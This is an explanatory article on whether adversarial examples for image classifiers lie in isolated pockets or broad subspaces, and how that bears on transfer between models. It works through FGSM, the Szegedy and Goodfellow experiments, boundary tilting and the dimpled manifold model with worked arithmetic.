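# Do adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or broad subspaces, and does the answer explain why they transfer between models?

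## What are adversarial examples, pockets and subspaces?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a well-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person sees no difference.

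Adversarial examples affect other models besides deep neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces those against linear spam filters back to 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, which described the misclassified inputs as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Goodfellow and colleagues replied a year later that adversarial examples occur in "broad subspaces". Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy worked on both papers. Both terms are geometric and make sense only if an image is treated as a point in a space.

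### Images as points

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If the brightness of each pixel is a number between 0 and 1, an image is a list of 784 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 784 dimensions, much as two coordinates fix a point on a map. All possible images of this size fill a cube in that space with sides of length 1.

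A classifier assigns one of ten labels, the digits 0 to 9, to every point of that cube, including the vast majority that look like static. These labels divide the cube into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The boundary is a 783-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional cube, just as a border on a flat map is a line.

The perturbation, written r, is the change the attacker adds to the original input x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size r may have, and a norm is a rule for measuring that size. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel.

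How much a budget lets an attacker change an image depends on the norm used to measure it. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.25, for an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) allowed an ℓ2 length of 5 on the same digits, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white or to shift every pixel by about 0.18. Changes of this size are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify their budget by arguing that an MNIST pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily.

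An adversarial example is usually defined as an altered input x′ that lies within distance ε of the original input x but gets a different label from the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes this as d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x), where ŷ is the model's label. If the model classifies x correctly, all the misclassified points within the budget ε make up the adversarial region of x. A larger budget gives a larger region, so any claim about the region's shape holds only for a stated budget.

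To find a point in the region, an attacker commonly uses the loss, a number J(x, y) that measures how badly the model's output for x fits the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise it. The input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens, and together the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget:

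r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The method needs a single gradient calculation. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but does not guarantee one.

Szegedy and colleagues had used a slower search for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. On two MNIST networks with two hidden layers each, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.058 and 0.065, or ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. These lengths are small compared with the distance of 28 between opposite corners of the cube, so the decision boundary passes very near ordinary digits.

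### Transfer between models

The input gradient depends on the model's parameters, which a real-world attacker rarely knows. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box and an attack with little or no knowledge black-box. An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model, the source, and a different model, the target, misclassifies it. An attacker can therefore use a white-box attack on the source to carry out a black-box attack on the target. Newer papers often call the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim", as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) does.

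The attacker trains a source model for the same task, uses its gradients to make adversarial images, and submits those images to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a strict version in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the examples. The method works only if separately trained models make mistakes on the same altered inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found that this happens even with networks trained on disjoint halves of the MNIST training images.

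To measure how far errors are shared, Tramèr and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fool the source and whose originals both models classified correctly. The transfer rate is the share of those examples that also fool the target. Suppose both models classify 960 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools the source on 800 of those, and 600 of the 800 also fool the target. The transfer rate is then 75%. Many papers report a looser figure, such as the "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which is the percentage of all images that the target misclassifies. If the target also misclassifies 40 of the other 200 images, its fooling rate is 640 of 1,000, or 64%. That figure mixes transfer with failed attacks and with mistakes the target would have made anyway.

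### Four properties of a misclassified region

The question of whether the misclassified inputs near an image form a pocket or something broader covers four separate properties, and a finding about one need not settle the others.

Volume is the amount of space that misclassified inputs take up, and it depends on which inputs one counts. Tramèr and colleagues write that adversarial examples occupy a negligible fraction of the input space, while Goodfellow and colleagues write that most of the space consists of adversarial examples and "rubbish class" examples. The two statements are compatible because the second also counts rubbish-class inputs, which are mostly far from any real image and which a person would put in no class, though a model labels them anyway. For the region around one image, the useful measure is the fraction of points within the budget that are misclassified, which is also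 the chance that a randomly chosen point there is misclassified.

Closeness is the length of the shortest perturbation that causes a model to misclassify an input x. A thin region of misclassified inputs can have almost no volume and still lie very close to x.

A region is connected if you can travel between any two of its points without leaving it. A pocket here means a small, isolated region surrounded by correctly classified inputs. Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, an extreme case in which misclassified points lie close to every image but no path of misclassified points joins any two of them.

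The remaining property is the number of mutually perpendicular directions in which a step from x, within the budget, causes misclassification. Each of these is called an adversarial direction. They must be perpendicular because two nearly parallel steps are almost the same attack and should not be counted twice.

### A flat boundary in two and three dimensions

A single adversarial region can be close to the original input, connected, and reachable from it in many directions while filling almost no volume. The simplest case to start with is a plane divided by a straight line, where every point beyond the line is misclassified. The original input x lies at distance 1 from the line, and the ℓ2 budget is 2.5. The points within the budget fill a disc around x, and the adversarial region is the segment of the disc beyond the line. This region is connected, comes within distance 1 of x, and takes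 up about a quarter of the disc.

The shortest path across a straight decision boundary is perpendicular to it. If that path has length 1, a step at an angle θ to it must have length 1/cos θ to reach the boundary. Two steps perpendicular to each other, each at 45° to the shortest path, therefore cross after a length of about 1.41. This is well within the perturbation budget, so both directions are adversarial.

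In three dimensions the line becomes a flat wall and the disc becomes a ball. If x is at the corner of a box, the wall can cut across that corner at the same angle to all three edges that meet there. These edges are perpendicular to one another. Each is about 55° from the shortest path to the wall and reaches the wall at a distance of 1.73 from x, so all three are adversarial directions.

In a space with enough dimensions, k mutually perpendicular steps with equal tilt each cross the boundary at a length of √k. Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma that implies no other arrangement fits more perpendicular steps within the same length. A budget of 2.5 therefore allows six directions (√6 ≈ 2.45) but not seven (√7 ≈ 2.65), even in 784 dimensions. The table gives the results of this calculation, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

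| Dimensions of the space | Distance from x to the region | Pieces | Perpendicular adversarial directions | Share of the points within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | about 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | about 22% |
| 784 | 1 | 1 | 6 | less than 1 in 10³¹ |

The volume collapses because, in a space of many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a random step barely moves an input toward the decision boundary. Random noise would therefore rarely find adversarial examples even if they filled one broad region behind a flat boundary, and its failure to find them is not evidence that they lie in isolated pockets. Measurements on real models fit this picture in one respect. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on average, the decision boundary is nearest in adversarial directions and farther away in random ones. But real boundaries can also bend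 and break up, and only experiments can show how much.

### Two senses of "subspace"

In linear algebra, a subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. An adversarial region is not a subspace in this sense, because it stops at the decision boundary and at the edge of the budget. It also has as many dimensions as the space around it. If a misclassified image lies away from the boundary, a small enough change to any of its 784 pixels leaves it misclassified, so the region extends in all 784 dimensions. Similarly, the segment of the disc is two-dimensional, like the plane that contains it.

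The literature uses "subspace" both loosely, for a region, and strictly, for a flat space through the origin, sometimes within a few lines. Goodfellow and colleagues use it loosely when they write of "broad subspaces". The "1-D subspace" that they say FGSM defines is a line through the original image, which fits the strict sense if we take that image as the origin. Tramèr and colleagues report that adversarial examples "span a contiguous subspace of large (~25) dimensionality". The 25 is the average number of perpendicular directions that fool both a source and a target model. It is the dimension of the flat space those directions span, not of the region itself, which has 784 dimensions on MNIST.

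Here, "adversarial region" means the full set of misclassified inputs within the budget, and "adversarial subspace" means the span of several perpendicular adversarial directions. Not every perturbation in the span causes a misclassification, because some are too short to reach the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the span also includes the reverse of every successful perturbation, which points away from the boundary. Researchers have to sample the longer perturbations in a span to find out how many of them fool a real network.

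### The question in two parts

Even a complete description of one model's adversarial regions would not show whether its adversarial examples transfer to another model. Suppose that two models have flat boundaries at distance 1 from the same image, one to the north and the other to the east. Each model has a close, connected adversarial region. An attacker who steps north, along the first model's input gradient, fools that model but gets no closer to the second model's boundary. If both boundaries were to the north, the same step would fool both models. Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients at the same input, measures this difference. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

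One part of the question is therefore the shape of adversarial regions in trained models: how close they are to ordinary inputs, whether they are connected, and in how many directions an attacker can enter them. The other is whether that shape explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, or whether transfer depends more on where different models' regions lie relative to one another.

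## Why were adversarial examples first described as pockets?

When Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, many arguments for neural networks relied on an assumption called smoothness: within some small radius of a training image, the model gives the correct class a high probability. They tested it by searching for the smallest change that breaks it. For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label l, the search is for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

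minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier problem:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss now measures how badly the model's output fits the wrong label, so lowering it pulls the image toward that label. The number c sets a price on the size of the change. For each c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows gradients while keeping every variable between fixed limits. If c is too high, the change stays tiny and the label does not switch. If c is too low, the change is longer than it needs to be. The best approximation comes from the highest c that still produces the wrong label. (The paper asks for the "minimum c", apparently a slip.)

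The search succeeded on every image tested. On AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, the changes to 64 images averaged 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The contrast with random noise

The pocket description is based on comparing adversarial changes with random noise. On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root-mean-square) cut accuracy to 0% for a linear classifier and for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the adversarial changes, it made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on two networks that each had two hidden layers.

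Szegedy and colleagues therefore called adversarial examples "low-probability (high-dimensional) 'pockets'". They were concerned that training networks on randomly deformed copies of images, as other researchers were doing, is an inefficient way to remove the errors if random changes miss them. They instead mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for dropout, a standard technique against overfitting. The term "pockets" described how hard the errors are to find. Szegedy and colleagues had not measured how far a misclassified region extends or what surrounds it.

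As the flat-boundary example showed, random noise rarely crosses even a flat boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the distance to a flat boundary in a random direction is typically about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of pixels. On MNIST, √d is 28, well above the factor of 16 in the noise comparison.

An adversarial change of 0.063 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 1.76. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary helps to cross it, and that component has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of pixels. It exceeds 1.76 about 4% of the time. If all nine wrong labels had flat boundaries at that distance, noise would cross at least one of them at most about 35% of the time. The observed error rate was 49%, so this comparison gives no reason to think that the misclassified regions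 were harder to hit than the far side of a flat boundary.

Three of the six MNIST models in the paper could not have contained pockets because they were linear classifiers, which score each label by a weighted sum of the pixels. The region where such a model gives any one label has flat sides and no dents, so a straight line that leaves it never re-enters. Correctly classified points therefore cannot surround a misclassified one. The linear model with the weakest regularisation (a penalty on large weights) still needed an average change of only 0.062 to misclassify images, about as much as the networks with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues later cited the vulnerability of linear models as evidence against attributing adversarial examples to nonlinearity.

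### The comparison with the rational numbers

At the end of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a network can do well on new images if almost every one of them has an adversarial example close to it. As a "possible explanation", they suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets rarely or never contain one, yet the set of them is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". They added that they did not deeply understand how often such examples appear.

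This is a much stronger claim than the one about pockets, because a pocket can have some width and a single rational number has none. The rational numbers are the fractions of whole numbers. They are dense, meaning that every interval contains one, but together they have zero total length, so a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier. Its task is to label positive numbers "+" and negative numbers "−", and it gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. On randomly drawn test numbers it scores 100%. But while it labels √2 correctly, it mislabels 1.4142, a rational number only about 0.00001 away. Keeping more decimals of √2 gives an adversarial example as close to it as you like.

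The classifier shows that a model can in principle have perfect test accuracy and still have an adversarial example beside every input. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, and "by what mechanism" training would create the pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the high nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that an ordinary decision boundary can lie close to the data. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) raises a similar doubt, calling it unusual for a network to learn a boundary that resembles the arrangement of rational and irrational numbers.

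Test accuracy cannot show how adversarial examples are distributed among inputs. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* records a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014 at which Martin Azizyan pointed out that a model could get a dense set of inputs wrong without affecting its risk, meaning its average error on random inputs. The presenter agreed but doubted that anyone could prove such a set existed.

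### Why the comparison cannot hold literally

The way a network calculates its labels rules out the literal version. A standard network gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one. It computes these scores from sums, products and functions without jumps, so they vary continuously with the input. Suppose that at an adversarial example x′, a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by g > 0. By continuity, this lead changes by less than g at every point within some distance δ > 0 of x′. The wrong label therefore still beats the correct one at all of these points, and the model misclassifies them too.

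Every such adversarial example therefore sits inside a small ball of misclassified points. Likewise, if an image is correctly classified and its label scores strictly higher than every other, a small ball around it contains no errors, so the errors are not dense. The argument leaves out only exact ties, which lie on the decision boundary. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) uses the same continuity step for idealised Bayesian networks, which average the outputs of many networks, and presents it as refuting the dense-set hypothesis.

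The guaranteed ball may be extremely small. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can stretch the distance between two inputs, which was 20 for the first layer and 4 for the last. The product of the eight limits is about 5.6 million. If the correct label leads a rival by 10 points, the lead is therefore guaranteed to survive any change with an ℓ2 length below roughly one millionth. This guarantee rules out a dense set of adversarial examples but is a poor measure of real robustness, because the true stretching near a given image may be far smaller than the limit. A related criticism in the reading-group notes is that the limit applies to the whole input space rather than the neighbourhood of any one image.

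Density is also unnecessary for solving the original puzzle. In a space of many dimensions, a solid region can lie close to almost every point. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that puts numbers on this. Suppose that the probability density of one class of images never exceeds U anywhere in the unit cube, and that the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. The chance that an image of the class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, is then at least

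1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a chance of at least 99.3%. The result does not depend on the shape of the classifier's regions.

Real images are spread very unevenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as image resolution rises. U then grows so fast that the theorem no longer guarantees anything, yet adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolution. The theorem therefore shows that errors can be close to nearly every input without being dense, but it does not explain why trained networks have them.

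With literal density excluded, the dispute is about size and shape: how far the solid regions extend, and whether they join up.

### What happened when the changes grew

The paper's transfer experiments offer some evidence on the size of the pockets. Szegedy and colleagues write that one would expect the exact form of the smallest changes to be a random artefact of a particular training run. If so, changes made for one network should have little effect on another.

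In their first experiment, image changes made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units produced a 6.6% error rate on a network with two layers of 200 units. Changes made for the larger network produced a 20.3% error rate on the smaller one. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered images. Changes made for the most heavily regularised linear model produced higher error rates on the two networks, 48.1% and 47%. But those changes were also more than twice as large, at 0.14 per pixel, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase was due to their size and how much to the source model.

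A second experiment separated them. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A and learned from the other half. They made minimal adversarial changes to the test images for each network. They then kept the direction of each change and lengthened it to 0.1 per pixel. (They call this a 40% increase, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two-thirds.)

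| Changes made for | Tried on | Error at about 0.06 per pixel | Error at 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same data) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (different data) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (different data) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (different data) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (different data) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

These figures count all errors, including those each network makes on roughly 2% of unaltered test images. Noise of the same size barely raised the error rate, so the large increase in the last column comes from the direction of the changes, not just their size.

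Lengthening the changes made for A increased the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images from about 1.7 to 2.8. A misclassified all of the lengthened examples, and B's error rate nearly quadrupled. If A's errors lay in small pockets at a distance of 1.7, the longer step would have overshot them and landed among correctly classified points. B's error rate should have fallen if it had pockets in the same places.

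Both results fit adversarial regions that continue beyond the boundary. The search for a minimal change stops as soon as it crosses A's boundary. If B's boundary lies slightly farther out in the same direction, the example fails to transfer, but a longer step crosses both boundaries. The error rates at 0.06 are therefore low partly because the attack is designed to make the smallest change that fools A.

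The test could not rule out long, narrow corridors of errors leading away from each image, because it checked only one additional point per image, in a direction already known to cause errors. The networks were also small and classified only handwritten digits. Lengthening the changes did not remove the effect of training data. At 0.1 per pixel, error rates were 96% to 98% between networks trained on the same half of the data and 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. Sharing layer sizes did not make up for this difference. The lengthened changes made for C fooled B, which had different layer sizes, almost twice as often as they fooled A, which had the same layer sizes as C.

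## Why would a nearly linear model have broad adversarial regions?

When Szegedy and colleagues made their adversarial changes larger, the networks kept making errors, as one would expect if misclassified regions continue beyond the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect such regions. They argued that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, and that a linear response in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

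### The worst change to a linear score

An image file with 8 bits per pixel records no difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two images differ by less than that in every pixel, there is no good reason for a classifier to label them differently. A linear model may still do so because many tiny changes can add up.

Take a model that chooses between two labels using a weighted sum of n pixels:

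w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a positive score gives the correct label for x. Adding a perturbation r changes the score to w·x + w·r, so the attacker wants w·r to be as negative as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes its own term, wᵢrᵢ, and the attacker can choose each one separately. The lowest possible value of a term is −ε|wᵢ|, which comes from moving the pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The worst perturbation is therefore −ε·sign(w), or +ε·sign(w) if the attacker wants to raise the score instead. Either way, the score shifts by

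ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. With ten labels, the same calculation applies to the difference between two labels' scores, which is also a weighted sum of the pixels (plus a constant).

The adversarial region is broad because an attack succeeds whenever w·r is below −w·x, and many perturbations besides the worst one can meet that condition. Every direction with a negative w·r lowers the score, and a long enough step in any of them crosses the decision boundary. These directions fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. The budget limits the size of the step, so it determines how many of these directions reach the boundary.

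As in the flat-boundary example, the region is also connected, since any blend of two successful perturbations succeeds too.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as on MNIST, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The model gives the image a score of 4, and the budget ε is 0.25. We ignore the limits on pixel values to keep the arithmetic simple.

The worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8, from 4 to −5.8. If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random, each pixel still shifts the score by 0.0125, but the shifts mostly cancel. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, so crossing the boundary by chance would take a shift of more than 11 standard deviations.

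A pattern of ups and downs that matches the worst one on k pixels lowers the score by 0.0125 × (2k − 784). This drop exceeds 4 when k is at least 553, so the attacker can get up to 231 pixels wrong and still succeed. A random pattern matches on 392 pixels on average and reaches 553 only about once in 7 × 10³⁰ attempts. But there are about 10²³⁶ patterns, so more than 10²⁰⁵ of them succeed. Adversarial perturbations can be extremely numerous even though random sampling would almost never find one.

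| Budget ε | Largest shift in the score | Matching pixels needed | Share of patterns that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | impossible | none |
| 0.125 | 4.9 | 713 of 784 | about 1 in 10¹³⁴ |
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 553 of 784 | about 1 in 7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 473 of 784 | about 1 in 250 million |

Successful patterns can look very different. Two patterns that are each wrong on a separate set of 231 pixels differ on 462 pixels and are about 100° apart. But only a few can be mutually perpendicular. The weights have an ℓ2 length of 1.4, so the boundary is 4/1.4 ≈ 2.86 away. Each pattern has an ℓ2 length of 7, so by the √k rule for flat boundaries, at most six mutually perpendicular patterns can cross it.

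Goodfellow and colleagues write that the direction "need only have positive dot product" with the gradient, provided ε is large enough. The condition on ε is important because half of the patterns that lower the score here lower it by less than about 0.24. To cross the boundary with one of those, the attacker would need an ε above 4, more than four times the full range from black to white.

### From linear models to networks

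Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to networks by citing how engineers design them. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both consist of linear pieces, which makes networks easier to train. Engineers also tune units with an S-shaped response to stay mostly on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

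If the loss is close to linear around x, then J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + r·∇ₓJ(x, y). The input gradient takes the place of the weights, and the worst perturbation is the one that FGSM computes. For a linear model with two labels, FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of models:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
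| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A softmax classifier is a linear model that converts its scores into probabilities. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and their pixel values were rescaled to have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs close to certain learned points. Its confidence was 60.6% on ordinary test images but only 1.2% on the altered images it misclassified.

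The linear model had the highest error rate and the RBF network the lowest, which fits the linear explanation. Rotating an image by a small angle toward the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples, so the exact sign pattern was not essential. This is what one would expect if many directions work.

Training on images with random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples, as one would expect if such noise rarely pushes an image across the decision boundary. A maxout network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%.

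These error rates are weaker evidence that networks are linear across the whole budget. The smallest changes that fooled Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks averaged about 0.06 per pixel, and an FGSM step of 0.25 is about four times as large. A step that large can succeed even if the gradient at the original image only roughly predicts how the loss changes along it.

Networks can also learn to resist a single gradient step without losing their adversarial regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues included FGSM examples in training, a maxout network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But attacks that take several steps soon defeated networks trained this way (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*). These attacks can follow a curved loss surface. Adversarial examples can therefore exist even when a network is not linear over the full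 perturbation budget.

### Does high dimension bring the boundary closer?

Goodfellow and colleagues emphasised that the shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, n, even when the change to each pixel stays the same size. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score w·x also grows in proportion to n if typical weights and brightness values stay the same, so the ratio of the shift to the score does not change.

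They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and adding slight noise at both sizes. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both models misclassified 2.7% of ordinary test digits. Raising that to 99% took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many dimensions did not make the model noticeably easier to fool.

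The worked example follows the same pattern. With 40,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the score rises from 4 to about 204 and the worst shift rises from 9.8 to 500, so the worst shift is still 2.45 times the score. The standard deviation of the random shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, from 0.35 to 2.5. The distance to the boundary therefore increases from 11 to 82 standard deviations.

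Higher dimension therefore widens the gap between worst-case and random changes, even if it brings the boundary no closer. For any linear score, the worst shift exceeds the standard deviation of random sign noise by a factor of

(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

This factor is √n when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one pixel matters. It applies to noise that is independent in each pixel. Enlarging a noisy image enlarges its noise too, so the gap stays the same.

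Tanay and Griffin's second objection is a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM separated the classes perfectly by ignoring the left half and weighting the pixels on the right about equally. To change the SVM's label for an image whose right half is black, an attacker has to make that half lighter than 50% grey on average. Continuing in the same direction produces an image that belongs to the white class.

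With a budget of 0.25, no attack on this model can succeed, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs. The misclassified side of its boundary is still a half-space, but it is farther away than the budget allows. Linearity therefore explains why an adversarial region within the budget would be broad, but not why a trained model's boundary lies so close to ordinary images.

Shafahi and colleagues likewise argue that vulnerability comes mainly from the distribution of the data rather than its dimension. Their theorem about images in a cube holds for a boundary of any shape. In their version for points on a sphere, a flat cut through the centre is the safest way to divide the sphere in half, because it leaves the fewest points within a given distance of the other side.

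### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin suggested that training can tilt a flat boundary toward the data. The boundary is as far as possible from the average images of two classes when it crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle. If the images hardly vary along some other direction, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is almost always black, tilting the boundary toward that direction barely affects which side each image falls on. But tilting it by an angle θ multiplies its distance from each average by cos θ, which brings it closer to both.

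In an example from the paper, the data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points, so it would hardly affect test accuracy. But if the averages lie along the first axis, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

Tanay and Griffin showed experimentally that training can cause this kind of tilt. They replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. An SVM that allowed some training errors learned a boundary only 3° from the best one. An SVM required to fit every training image, including the noise, learned a boundary tilted by 87°. Barely visible, fine-grained changes then made this linear model misclassify images from the same two classes, which had previously had no adversarial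 examples.

On MNIST 3s and 7s, the boundary's tilt rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. In an extreme case, rescaling the data to magnify directions in which it hardly varied put the boundary about 10⁻¹⁸ from the images in pixel distance, yet test error was only 1.5%. At that distance, random noise also changed the labels. The usual contrast between adversarial changes and noise therefore depends on the boundary being close but not extremely close.

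The region behind a tilted flat boundary is still a half-space, so boundary tilting predicts broad adversarial regions, as the linear argument does. Tilting also makes these regions broader for a given perturbation size, because it brings the boundary closer to the data. By the √k rule, halving the distance to the boundary quadruples the number of mutually perpendicular directions that can reach it.

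The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that overfitting causes a nonlinear version of tilting in deep networks, but they did not demonstrate it. They also wrote that they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how curved boundaries could come to lie close to the data. It starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The network is trained only on images near this surface, so the boundary can take any shape elsewhere.

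Shamir and colleagues trained a network to separate clusters of red and blue points on a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box. The network's decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. The researchers propose that training first pulls the boundary close to the sheet, which they call clinging, and then pushes it to the correct side of each cluster, which they call dimpling.

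A network can keep the dimples shallow if its output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. The shortest way across the boundary is then a tiny step off the sheet, while the nearest real image of the other class may be far away along it. This would also explain why most adversarial perturbations look like noise rather than like the class they lead to.

Shamir and colleagues tested the model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Attacks confined to directions off the manifold needed only slightly longer perturbations than unrestricted attacks. Perturbations had to be much longer when attacks were confined to the manifold, and they made visible changes, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

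The evidence for the two phases of training is weaker. The researchers could watch the boundary cling and dimple only in two and three dimensions. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly and then fluctuated, as the two-phase account predicts, but it was already small before training began.

The dimpled manifold model predicts broad regions. Shamir and colleagues describe "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" above and below the manifold, which the network assigns to a class although they look like nothing in it. A single dimple can cover several training images, and the distance to the boundary is tiny by comparison. If the dimples are this wide and gentle, the boundary is almost flat on the scale of an adversarial perturbation, and the √k rule should hold approximately. The model does not require the boundary to be flat over longer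 distances or the misclassified inputs to form a single connected region across the whole space. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as the main open problem.

### Networks with random weights

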